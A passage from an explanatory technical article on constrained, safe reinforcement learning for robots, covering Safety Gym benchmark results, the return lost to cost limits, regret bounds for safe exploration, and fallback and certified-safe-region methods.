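Researchers don't know $J^*$ on a robot task either. They compare the constrained agent with an unconstrained one they trained themselves, which also has a shortfall. If the unconstrained vehicle had learned to take the fast route on only half its trips, it would earn 7, and the overcautious learner would appear to lose 3 instead of 6. Errors of this size occur in practice. On OmniSafe's benchmark page, three libraries' versions of unconstrained PPO scored 2,680, 1,835 and 839 on the running task Hopper.

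### The Safety Gym measurement

Ray and colleagues made the first broad measurement of the gap in 2019, on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym. These combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter. The Point robot has one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to successive goals, while avoiding things like danger areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe path.

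Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment. To average over environments, Ray and colleagues divided each agent's return by PPO's final return in the same environment. They divided its excess cost by PPO's excess cost, and its cost rate by PPO's cost rate. The averages over all 18 environments were:

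| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

TRPO-Lagrangian nearly met the cost limit and earned about 30% of TRPO's return. Its small violation may be partly noise, because the formula counts any run below the limit as zero. An agent whose cost varies around the limit of 25 therefore still gets a violation score slightly above zero.

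CPO kept far more return, but its excess cost was more than half of PPO's. Under Ray and colleagues' ranking rule, any agent that meets the limit ranks above any agent that doesn't, so CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods. This contradicted the 2017 results, and OpenAI called it surprising. Between two agents that meet the limit, one ranks higher only if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. Neither Lagrangian method ranks above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

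### What the cost rate leaves out

With 1,000 steps per episode and a cost limit of 25, the average cost per training episode is within the limit if the cost rate is at most 0.025. Ray and colleagues count all the cost, not just the excess over the limit, because equal costs usually mean equal risk. A run that breaks the limit can therefore have a lower cost rate than one that never does. For example, a run with a steady cost of 24 per episode never breaks the limit and has a cost rate of 0.024, while a run that alternates between 0 and 30 breaks it in every other episode but has a cost rate of only 0.015.

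A rate also doesn't reflect how long the agent trained. At a rate of exactly 0.025, a Point or Car run includes 250,000 unsafe steps and a Doggo run includes 2.5 million, yet both would count as safe on average. For a real robot, the total would matter at least as much as the rate, and an algorithm that learns the task in a tenth of the steps would cause a tenth of the damage at the same rate.

### Is the gap larger for complex robots?

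Ray and colleagues also report averages for each robot and each level of clutter. Dividing TRPO-Lagrangian's return by TRPO's gives the share of return that the constrained agent kept:

| Environments | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.436 | 0.565 | 39% |
| Car | 1.158 | 0.374 | 32% |
| Doggo | 0.688 | 0.054 | 8% |
| Level 1, all robots | 1.127 | 0.509 | 45% |
| Level 2, all robots | 1.061 | 0.153 | 14% |

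The share falls as the robot becomes harder to control, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that constrained learning works only in low dimensions. The difference between Point and Car is not robust, since with PPO in place of TRPO, Point kept 35% and Car kept 37%. Only Doggo clearly differs from the other two, because PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing on it.

Unconstrained agents learned to walk well with Doggo, so its legs alone don't explain this. Lagrangian agents earned useful returns with robots that don't have to walk. Ray and colleagues conclude that the algorithms struggled to learn walking and safety together. One plausible reason is that a clumsy robot bumps into things before it earns much reward, so the Lagrange multiplier rises early and standing still becomes the best response. CPO avoided this problem on Doggo only because it hardly enforced the cost limit, and its excess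 cost was slightly higher than PPO's.

Stooke and colleagues later trained Doggo to press buttons with fairly high returns, using PID control and a cost limit of 200. So a constrained agent can learn to control all 12 joints, at least under a looser limit.

Clutter reduced the share about as sharply as the choice of robot did. It can also increase the reward lost to the constraint, because a crowded room forces any robot to take longer detours. This loss might differ between robots too, since a four-legged robot may have more trouble passing between obstacles than a point robot.

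The experiment has other weaknesses. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the results don't show the best each can do. Three runs is very few. In OmniSafe's later tests, PPO-Lagrangian's return on the easier Point goal task averaged 13.0 with a standard deviation of 7.0, so an average over three runs would have a standard error of 4. For CPO, Ray and colleagues left out the learned failure predictor that had removed most of its remaining violations in 2017. This omission doesn't affect the shares in the table, but it makes the comparison between CPO and the Lagrangian methods less fair.

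### Bounding the best feasible return

None of these scores separates the loss the constraint makes unavoidable from the agent's shortfall against the best feasible policy, because none includes an estimate of the best feasible return. Suppose a constrained vehicle earns 4 and an unconstrained one earns 10, so the constrained vehicle keeps 40% of the unconstrained return. If the limit is 0, always taking the slow route is the best feasible policy, and the constraint accounts for the whole loss of 6. If the limit is 0.3, the best feasible policy earns 5.8, so 1.8 of the loss is shortfall.

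The return of any agent that meets the limit is a lower bound on the best feasible return. Duality gives an upper bound. Suppose we train an ordinary agent on reward minus $\nu$ times cost, for some penalty weight $\nu \ge 0$. If the agent maximises this penalised reward, no feasible policy can have a return above the agent's $J - \nu(J_C - d)$. In the two-road example, a weight of 5 gives 6.5 and a weight of 7 gives 6.1, so the best feasible return is at most 6.1. The slow route gives a lower bound of 4, so the overcautious learner's shortfall must be between 0 and 2.1. Trying more weights would reduce the upper bound to 5.8.

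On a robot, the upper bound is only an estimate, because the ordinary agent may not find the best policy for the penalised reward. A lower bound is more reliable as long as the agent's cost is clearly within the limit over enough episodes.

### The gap in later benchmarks

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended Safety Gym in *Safety-Gymnasium*, adding new robots, running tasks, camera images and multi-agent tasks, and analysed 16 algorithms on 54 environments. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them shaking, so scores from the two benchmarks aren't strictly comparable even when tasks share a name.

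OmniSafe's results for 14 of these tasks, again with a limit of 25, also include unconstrained agents. The numbers in brackets below are average costs. The digit after a task's name is the level of clutter.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | Share kept | Early-terminated TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,681 | 6,551 (59.6) | 75% | 6,332 (0.0) |
| Ant | 6,027 | 3,042 (19.5) | 50% | 3,053 (0.4) |
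| HalfCheetah | 6,491 | 2,885 (9.0) | 44% | 2,556 (0.1) |
| CarGoal1 | 36.6 | 27.0 (26.8) | 74% | 22.1 (18.0) |
| PointGoal1 | 27.2 | 18.5 (23.0) | 68% | 16.3 (22.1) |
| PointButton1 | 30.6 | 6.9 (31.2) | 23% | 9.5 (25.0) |
| PointGoal2 | 25.6 | 4.6 (26.0) | 18% | 8.6 (25.0) |
| CarGoal2 | 32.2 | 3.7 (40.0) | 11% | 7.1 (23.4) |
| CarButton1 | 22.0 | −0.4 (37.5) | none | 4.3 (25.0) |

The early-terminated agents train in episodes that stop once the cost reaches the limit.

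The number of dimensions predicts these results poorly. On Humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian kept 73% of PPO's return at an average cost of only 5.9, although TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit. The much simpler Point robot kept less than a quarter of its return on PointButton1 while exceeding the limit. CPO met the limit on all six running tasks and exceeded it on all eight navigation tasks.

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) calls the running tasks relatively easy because they have no obstacles or random elements. It adds that a high score on them doesn't depend only on speed, which may explain why Humanoid keeps so much of its return under a speed limit. It also notes that most earlier Safety Gym research used the easiest environment, the Point robot's goal task. The literature may therefore make the gap look smaller than it is in cluttered rooms.

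*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the original claim about dimension. Its benchmark gives every algorithm the same TRPO base and network size, so differences between agents come from how each handles safety. Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that CPO-type methods learned safe policies on low-dimensional robots but struggled with more complex ones, and they attribute this to the difficulty of approximating the cost. Even here, complexity is hard to define, since GUARD's humanoid has fixed arms and only 6 motors, fewer than its four-legged ant (8) or two-legged walker (10).

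#### Two tasks with opposite answers

In the running tasks, the designers' choice of speed limit determines how much reward an agent gives up to satisfy the constraint. According to *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), a robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step where it moves faster than half the top speed of a PPO agent trained for 1 million steps. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) gives the same rule but with 10 million steps. An agent usually runs faster after more training, so the 10-million-step rule would usually set a looser limit.

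The rule can be used to roughly split the gap on HalfCheetah, where PPO earned 6,922 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,946. Suppose that return is proportional to speed and that the speed limit is half of this PPO agent's speed. A feasible agent could run at the speed limit on 975 steps and at full speed on the other 25, for a return of about 3,550. The constraint would then make about 3,370 of the gap unavoidable, or around 85%, and the remaining 600 or so would be PPO-Lagrangian's shortfall from what a feasible agent could earn. The Ant results also suggest a small shortfall, since two quite different constrained methods both earned about 3,050.

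The results look very different on PointGoal1, where TRPO earned 27.2 and TRPO-Lagrangian 18.5, a gap of 8.7. In *CSPO*'s tests, which also used OmniSafe's library, the best feasible agent on the Point robot's goal task earned 23.8. If both tests used the same version of the task, at least 5.3 of the gap was learning shortfall. The constraint itself would account for at most 3.4, assuming that 27.2 is close to the best unconstrained return.

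For PointGoal2, the bounds are too wide to be much use. Early-terminated TRPO earned 8.6 before its episodes ended. If the robot could then stand still in a safe place for the remaining steps, it would keep that return and stay within the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian would fall short of the best return possible within the limit by at least 4, out of a gap of 21. The table doesn't show how much of the other 17 is due to the limit itself. The same reasoning is weaker for the button tasks, because moving objects can hit a robot that is standing still.

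### Agents that learn a model

An agent with a model of its environment can predict what an action would cost before taking it. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, built such an agent by adding constraints to DreamerV3, an unconstrained agent that learns a neural-network model from its own experience. One version of SafeDreamer plans each action like this:

1. Sample many short sequences of actions, and use the model to predict the reward and cost of each.
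2. If enough sequences are within the cost limit, select the ones among them with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, select the ones with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Sample new sequences close to those, and repeat the selection several times.
4. Take the first action of a sequence from the final round, then plan again.

Planning at every step is slow, so another version trains an ordinary policy on imagined 15-step sequences, with a Lagrange multiplier on the predicted cost.

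Huang and colleagues tested both kinds on five navigation tasks with camera images, using five runs of 2 million steps. The version that trains a policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained agent with a learned model, but incurred 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward while incurring almost no cost.

This suggests that the constraint reduces return only slightly, if at all, on those two tasks, even with a limit near zero, which fits the estimate for PointGoal1 above. But DreamerV3 trained for only 2 million steps, so its return may still have been below the best unconstrained return. A comparison after longer training, once the unconstrained agent's return has plateaued, would be more convincing.

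The best version of SafeDreamer depended on the task. On PointButton1, where obstacles move, planning at each step earned more reward than the trained policy. On PointPush1, the quickest method is to wedge the robot's front into a gap in the box. The trained policy learned to do this, but the planners had difficulty finding it, probably because they tried too few action sequences and looked only a short way ahead.

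### Agents that reuse old data

CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian collect fresh data for every policy update. Off-policy methods store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it, so they usually need fewer environment steps. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) suggest in *SGPC* that off-policy constrained agents fall short because the usual swings in the Lagrange multiplier keep pushing the policy out of the feasible set. In their account, the agent then gathers little data on feasible behaviour, so its reward estimates are least reliable where it needs them to find the best feasible policy.

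Their remedy gives the policy a safer action to imitate during training. If the policy proposes action $a$ in state $s$, SGPC samples small changes $\Delta a$ and picks the one that minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{sgp}}\|\Delta a\|_1 + \max\big(0,\; Q_C(s, a+\Delta a) - d\big),$$

where $Q_C$ is the predicted total cost of taking an action and following the policy afterwards. "No change" is always one of the options. Suppose the limit is 25 and the proposed action has a predicted cost of 40. A change of size 0.2 would lower this to 28, and one of size 1.5 would lower it to 24. With $\lambda_{\text{sgp}} = 5$, the three options score 15, 4 and 7.5, so SGPC picks the small change. It pulls the policy towards the safer action over many updates, but never alters what the robot does in the environment.

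Liu and colleagues report that adding SGPC to two common off-policy algorithms substantially reduced violations and swings in cost on several Safety Gymnasium tasks, with similar or better returns. If so, some of the earlier loss in return was a shortfall of the algorithms rather than a necessary result of the constraints.

In principle, though, SGPC could also widen the gap. It checks the predicted cost of each action, while the original limit applies to the average cost. In the delivery vehicle example, the fast route has a cost of 1, which is above the limit of 0.3, and switching to the slow route would meet the limit. The ideal version of SGPC therefore rejects the policy that takes the fast route 30% of the time and accepts only the slow route, for a return of 4. Liu and colleagues prove that their modified problem keeps the original optimum only if that optimum also passes the new check.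 The effect may be smaller on robots with many intermediate actions.

### Learning about danger without meeting it

In 2019, Ray and colleagues claimed that standard agents with neither a replay buffer nor a model face a fundamental limit on how safely they can train. Such agents learn what is unsafe only from recent data, so they have to keep encountering unsafe events. At a cost rate of 0.025, a batch of 30,000 steps contains about 750 unsafe steps. If the policy stopped causing unsafe events, the agent could no longer learn from the next batch which changes to the policy are dangerous.

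Taken literally, the claim is too strong. OmniSafe's early-terminated agents have no replay buffer or model, but on Humanoid both the PPO and TRPO versions finished with an average cost of 0.00 and returns above 6,300. A network's weights can retain what the agent learned from data it has since discarded. A speed limit is also easy to obey, because a robot can keep a margin by running slightly slower everywhere. The claim seems much closer to the truth in the cluttered rooms, where the obstacles are in new places each time and the same algorithms often used up the whole cost budget of 25.

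Memory alone does not remove the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), which introduces an agent called Safe SLAC, reports that when the multiplier was set from predicted costs over states in the replay buffer, the predictions were so biased that the agent couldn't learn safe policies. Standard corrections didn't help. Safe SLAC therefore sets the multiplier from the actual cost of each training episode. SGPC has a similar weakness and shifts its predictions to match the average cost in recent episodes, an adjustment that Liu and colleagues describe as a heuristic.

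A model isn't enough on its own either. Huang and colleagues reported that LAMBDA, which has a model, incurred about 17 times as much cost as SafeDreamer. They also found that SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost depended heavily on how well its model was trained and how large its internal state was. Even a planner with access to the true simulator struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, because it looked only a limited number of steps ahead and had no estimate of the cost beyond them.

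SafeDreamer is the best evidence for Ray and colleagues' suggestion that models would help. Huang and colleagues say it behaved safely from early in training, and after experiencing a few collisions it can practise avoiding them many times in its model. But it also differs from the older agents in its network, planning and training data, so the comparison can't show how much the model contributed. Its cost predictor also begins untrained, so the agent still needs some unsafe experience before it can recognise danger.

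## How exploration can proceed from a safe policy

A designer can reduce the agent's unsafe experience by supplying a starting policy that already keeps the expected cost within the limit. Such a policy usually earns little reward, so the agent still needs to learn a better one. It can improve the starting policy step by step, run it in most episodes and try something new in the rest, or switch to it whenever danger is near. All three approaches assume that the starting policy is safe, which the designer has to establish separately.

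### Improving the safe policy step by step

Before CPO, Achiam and colleagues considered a conservative update that adds a worst-case error term to the cost. If the first policy is feasible, this update always has a solution, because the agent can keep its current policy, whose error term is zero. Each update therefore produces another feasible policy. If the first policy exceeds the cost limit, the agent can't keep it, and every alternative has an error term, so the update may have no solution.

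A feasible starting policy guarantees a solution, but the policy also needs slack to make progress. Slack is the gap $d - J_C(\pi)$ between the cost limit and the policy's own cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the error term is 19.8 for every percentage point by which the policy moves, measured in average total variation distance. Suppose the limit is 25. If an update leaves the predicted cost unchanged, it can move a policy with a cost of 10 by at most 0.76 percentage points, and a policy with a cost of 20 by at most 0.25. At a cost of 25, the agent can make only changes that are predicted to lower the cost by more than the error term.

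CPO leaves out the error term, so starting from a feasible policy no longer guarantees that later policies are feasible. If the learned cost estimates are also too low, as Gao and colleagues found in several environments, the agent will reach the cost limit sooner than the estimates predict.

### Mixing the safe policy with an untried one

The agent can also leave the safe policy as it is and run a new policy in only some of the episodes. Let $c_0$ be the safe policy's expected cost, $U$ an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost, and $p$ the share of episodes that run the new policy. The average cost is at most $(1-p)\,c_0 + p\,U$, so the mixture stays within the limit if

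$$p \le \frac{d - c_0}{U - c_0}.$$

Suppose the delivery vehicle's safe policy takes the fast route on 10% of trips, for a cost of 0.1 and a return of 4.6. A new road has opened that pays 7 and costs 0.3 on average, but all the vehicle knows about its cost is that it can't exceed 1 per trip. With a limit of 0.3, the vehicle may take the new road on 0.2/0.9, or 22%, of trips. Those trips supply data, which lower the upper bound and raise the permitted share:

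| Upper bound on the new road's cost | Permitted share of trips | Expected return per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 7.0 |

If the observed costs average 0.3, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.5, at 95% confidence, after 38 trips on the new road. If 22% of trips use that road, this takes about 170 trips in total. A bound of 0.4 requires 150 trips on the new road, and a bound of 0.31 about 15,000. The bound never reaches 0.3, so the vehicle approaches the best feasible return without reaching it.

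The amount of slack determines how fast the vehicle can explore. If the safe policy has a cost of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the vehicle can initially take the new road on only 12.5% of trips. If the cost is 0.29, the share falls to 1.4%, and the vehicle needs about 2,700 trips in total to take the new road 38 times. With no slack, it can't try the new road at all.

The limit applies only to the average, so a single trip on the new road may still have a cost of 1. If even one such trip is unacceptable, mixing doesn't make the untried policy any safer to run.

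### Learning without violations in small problems

Some algorithms for finite CMDPs do this kind of mixing automatically, inside a linear programme. The policy's expected cost must stay within the limit in each of $K$ episodes. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total return the agent loses over those episodes compared with running the best feasible policy from the start. If regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples.

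In OptPess-LP, an algorithm by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, the agent knows a strictly safe policy and its expected cost. Each episode goes like this:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. Add a bonus to the estimated reward of every action in every state and a surcharge to its estimated cost. Both shrink with the square root of the number of visits.
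3. Recalculate the safe policy's cost with the surcharges. If the result is at least halfway between the policy's true cost and the limit, run the safe policy again.
4. Otherwise, solve a linear programme for the highest return, with bonuses, among policies whose cost, with surcharges, is within the limit. Run the solution.

With a safe cost of 0.1 and a limit of 0.3, the agent repeats the safe policy until that policy's surcharged cost falls below 0.2. The agent can then use the remaining slack to try unfamiliar actions. The bonuses encourage it to choose those actions, and the surcharges keep it from choosing them too often. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy used in every episode stays within the limit.

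A later analysis makes the role of mixing explicit. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, consider a mixture of the safe policy and the unknown best policy. Expressed in terms of cost, they prove for a single-step problem that the mixture passes the pessimistic check if the best policy's share is at most

$$\frac{m - w_0}{m - w_0 + w^*},$$

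where $m$ is the safe policy's slack, and $w_0$ and $w^*$ are the uncertainties about the costs of the safe policy and the best policy. If the new road is the best policy, its true cost is 0.3, so an upper bound of 1 means that $w^*$ is 0.7. With $m = 0.2$ and $w_0 = 0$, the formula gives 22%, and with an upper bound of 0.5 it gives 50%, as before. The agent never computes this mixture, which would require knowing the best policy. The proof needs it only to show that some good policy passes the check. When slack is small, the mixture contains little of the best policy, so the reward bonus has to be larger to make up the difference. That is why slack appears in the denominator of the regret bounds.

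#### What the regret bounds promise

In the table, $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $m$ is the slack. The bounds omit constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with $K$.

| Algorithm | Regret | Total violation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | Finite problem |
| OptPess-LP | $H^3S^{1.5}\sqrt{AK}/m$ | 0 | Known safe policy |
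| DOPE | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/m$ | 0 | Known safe policy |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/m$ | 0 | Known safe policy |

OptCMDP, the linear-programming method of Efroni and colleagues, has no safe policy to rely on. C-UCRL, from *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020), avoids violations, but it requires known transition probabilities, and its regret grows with the 3/4 power of the number of steps. Archana Bura and colleagues published DOPE in 2022. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), introduces DOPE+, which uses a tighter margin for errors in the transition probabilities. The main coefficient of this margin is $8\sqrt{H}$ instead of DOPE's $2H$, so the improvement appears only in episodes longer than 16 steps. The paper also repairs a gap in DOPE's proof, which assumes that the margins never increase, although DOPE's can.

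When slack is proportional to the episode length, the DOPE+ bound is within a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ of the known lower bound, $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$. But even a near-optimal bound can be weak. For a problem with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, rewards of at most 1 per step and a slack of 5, the DOPE+ bound on the average loss per episode is about $2{,}530/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This falls below 10, the largest possible loss, only after 64,000 episodes. With a slack of 1, it takes 1.6 million. The agent stays safe throughout, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it learns nothing useful before then.

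Some dependence on slack appears unavoidable. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves that, when rewards may change adversarially, regret must depend on slack if total violations grow more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound for a related single-step problem, equal to the larger of $\sqrt{AK}$ and $1/m^2$. The second term doesn't grow with $K$, so small slack might slow the agent only at the start. All existing safe algorithms have regret proportional to $\sqrt{K}/m$, and nobody knows whether the division by $m$ is necessary.

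Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists, and knows its constraint cost, but doesn't know which policy it is. Their algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, keeps the total violation below a constant however long training lasts. Safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in this total, so the guarantee is much weaker than zero violations in every episode. Yu and colleagues call a known safe policy necessary because the agent starts with no information about which other policies are safe.

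#### Removing the number of states

Every bound in the table depends on the number of states, which rules these algorithms out for robots. Kitamura and colleagues remove this dependence for problems where a known set of $n$ features describes each state and action, and where transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all linear in those features. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, searches over a single weight on safety instead of solving a linear programme. Higher weights favour caution over exploration. The agent repeatedly halves the interval of possible weights to find the lowest one that passes the pessimistic check. If even the highest weight fails, it runs the safe policy.

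The number of episodes that need the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of $K$, so going from a thousand episodes to a million roughly doubles it. Regret is of order $n^{2.5}H^4\sqrt{K}/m$, again with no violations. The method was the first for such problems to be safe in every episode with a manageable amount of computation. It doesn't cover deep reinforcement learning, because a neural network learns its features during training and nothing ensures that a robot's motion is linear in them.

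### Letting a safe policy take over near danger

Fallback methods let the agent explore freely until some measure of danger crosses a threshold, then switch to a more cautious policy. They differ mainly in which measure they use.

#### Being able to go back

Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed a measure of safety in 2012. As *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes it, an action is safe if the agent can still reach every other state afterwards. By this test, driving off a ledge is unsafe, but driving down a road is safe if there is a way back. The test doesn't require a list of hazards, but it can classify dangerous actions as safe. For example, a car that speeds through a crossing can endanger pedestrians and still drive back to where it started. Moldovan and Abbeel's method also requires exact planning, which limits it to small problems with discrete states.

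Eysenbach and colleagues use a weaker condition that a neural network can learn. One policy attempts the task and another, the reset policy, learns to return the robot to its starting condition. Before each action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is an estimate of the probability of getting back. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, more actions meet the threshold, and the agent can explore further.

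Eysenbach and colleagues counted hard resets, the times when a person would have to put the robot back by hand. In a small grid world with inescapable squares, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without slowing learning much. On a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck that can leave its reach, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but eventually matched its reward with half as many hard resets. On a task where a running robot can fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned substantially more reward, probably in part because the robot spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

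The remaining hard resets happen partly because the reset policy is untrained at first, so the robot begins in a safe place but cannot reliably return there. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train several estimates at once. The agent can stop when any of them falls below the threshold, which should prevent more accidents but may also block useful exploration.

#### Recovery RL

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict the probability of a future violation. The network first learns from existing data that include violations, before the robot attempts the task. They also train a recovery policy to make this probability as low as possible. During the task, the robot takes the recovery policy's action whenever the predicted probability for a proposed action exceeds a limit. Both the network and the recovery policy continue to learn from the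 robot's experience.

Replacing actions can interfere with the task policy's learning. Suppose the task policy proposes driving towards a wall and the recovery policy reverses the robot instead. If the agent learns only that reversing led away from the wall, the task policy never learns what follows from its own proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the outcome under the action that the task policy proposed, so the task policy learns as if driving towards a wall made the robot back away.

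The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five earlier ones on six simulated tasks, and reports that it traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the factor was 3. These figures combine successes with violations, so they don't mean that violations fell by the same factors. The method also needs someone to collect examples of violations first, which can be much less harmful than letting a learning agent cause them because a person can supervise the collection.

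#### Intervening on the advantage

SAILR, an algorithm that Nolan Wagener and colleagues published in 2021, switches to a backup policy when the cost advantage of a proposed action exceeds a threshold $\eta$. The cost advantage is the expected cost of taking the action and then following the backup policy, minus the expected cost of following the backup policy from the start.

The slack limits how high the threshold $\eta$ can be. The identity behind CPO's surrogate implies that the difference in expected cost between the agent and the backup policy is the expected sum of the advantages of the agent's actions. An accepted action adds at most $\eta$, and an action from the backup policy adds nothing on average. Over 100 steps without discounting, the agent's expected cost is therefore at most the backup policy's expected cost plus $100\eta$. If the backup policy has an expected cost of 0.1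 and the limit is 0.3, a threshold of 0.002 is low enough, provided that the advantages are exact.

When the backup policy takes over, SAILR ends the training episode so that the agent learns to avoid interventions. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that SAILR's guarantee of good final performance requires interventions to become rare, but that Wagener and colleagues give no formal conditions under which this happens.

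### Growing a certified region

Fallback methods usually rely on learned estimates of danger. Another line of research uses measurements to certify behaviours as safe, starting from a small set that the designer already knows is safe. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, does this for controller settings. It assumes that safety varies smoothly across settings, so if one setting is safe by some margin, nearby settings must be safe too.

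Suppose a vehicle has one setting between 0 and 1, and its hazard must stay at or below 0.3. The designer knows that the hazard changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting, a bound called a Lipschitz constant. At the seed, 0.2, the hazard is 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.2, so every setting within 0.1 of the seed is safe. The agent can now test 0.3. If the hazard there is 0.16, the margin is 0.14, so settings up to 0.37 are also safe. A hazard of 0.2 at 0.37 then extends the safe region to 0.42. If measurements are noisy, the agent uses an upper confidence bound on the hazard instead of the measured value.

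SafeOpt treats each trial as a single choice of settings and does not model how one state leads to another. SafeMDP, published by Matteo Turchetta and colleagues in 2016, extends the idea to the states of a finite MDP. Because an agent could get stuck in a state that looks safe, SafeMDP adds a form of reversibility, which means the agent must be able to reach a new state safely and get back to the region it already knows.

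Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues moved to continuous states in 2017. Their certified region contains states from which a controller provably brings the system back to a stable condition, such as a pendulum standing upright. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy that has to fall as the system returns. As the agent collects data inside the region, its model of the system becomes more accurate, and the agent can certify states further out. Wendl and colleagues note that the method is hard to apply in practice because the theory relies on manually resetting the system at every time step, and computing the region requires dividing the state space into a grid.

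#### Smoothness in high dimensions

Each measurement certifies only the points near it, so the number of measurements needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with the number of settings. With a slope of at most 2 and a margin of 0.2, one measurement covers an interval of width 0.2, so five could cover a single setting's whole range. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, two settings need 25 measurements, ten need almost 10 million, and the 32 state coordinates of CPO's ant need about $2\times10^{22}$. Tuning a policy network would take far more, since even the point robot's network had about 2,800 weights. These counts are underestimates, because the margin shrinks near the edge of the safe region and each measurement there covers less.

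The other difficulty is the assumed maximum slope. It has to hold everywhere, so one steep spot forces the agent to take small steps throughout the space. A legged robot's motion, for example, changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground. The standard cost in Safety Gym jumps from 0 to 1 on contact with an obstacle, so it has no finite maximum slope. If the designer's guess is too low, the agent may certify unsafe settings, and if it is too high, the agent may stay close to the seed.

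#### Good regions the seed can't reach

Suppose settings between 0.5 and 0.6 are dangerous but those above 0.6 are safe and more rewarding. An agent that starts at 0.2 and expands outwards only into settings it has certified as safe has to stop at 0.5, so it never learns about the better region, however long it trains. Requiring the agent to always be able to return can have the same effect. If the only road to a better depot is one-way, the agent won't take it.

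A limit on average cost is less strict. By the mixing formula, the agent can cross the dangerous stretch in a fraction of episodes, as long as it has slack. Averaging the occupancy measures of two feasible policies gives the occupancy measure of another feasible policy, so a path of feasible policies leads from any safe policy to the best feasible policy. A neural network that changes its weights gradually may not be able to follow that path, since it may be unable to represent the policies in between. If the limit is zero, there is no slack, and the agent can't cross the dangerous stretch, just as SafeOpt can't.

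Even without such a barrier, an agent that pursues reward alone can stop exploring too early, because the data needed to certify a better policy may lie along a route that offers little reward. Earlier methods, such as ActSafe (Yarden As and colleagues, 2025), first explored without regard to reward and then started the task. ActSafe's guarantee on return applies only to the final policy, so the agent's return during exploration may be arbitrarily poor.

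### A fallback that gives way as the agent learns

SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, combines a fallback with a growing safe set and pursues reward from the beginning. It learns a model of the environment with several neural networks and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. At each step of an episode, the agent adds up

- the discounted cost so far, and
- a pessimistic estimate of the discounted cost of taking the proposed action and following the starting policy from then on.

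The agent takes an action if the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of the action's cost is below the limit. Otherwise the starting policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 14. An action with an estimate of 9 is allowed because the total is 23, but one with an estimate of 12 is rejected because the total is 26. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty. If more data reduce that margin by 2, the second action's total falls to 24, and the agent can take it. The range of permitted behaviour can therefore grow without a grid of certified states. The rule also uses the budget more fully than a fixed threshold on each action would, since an agent that has incurred little cost so far can take more risk later.

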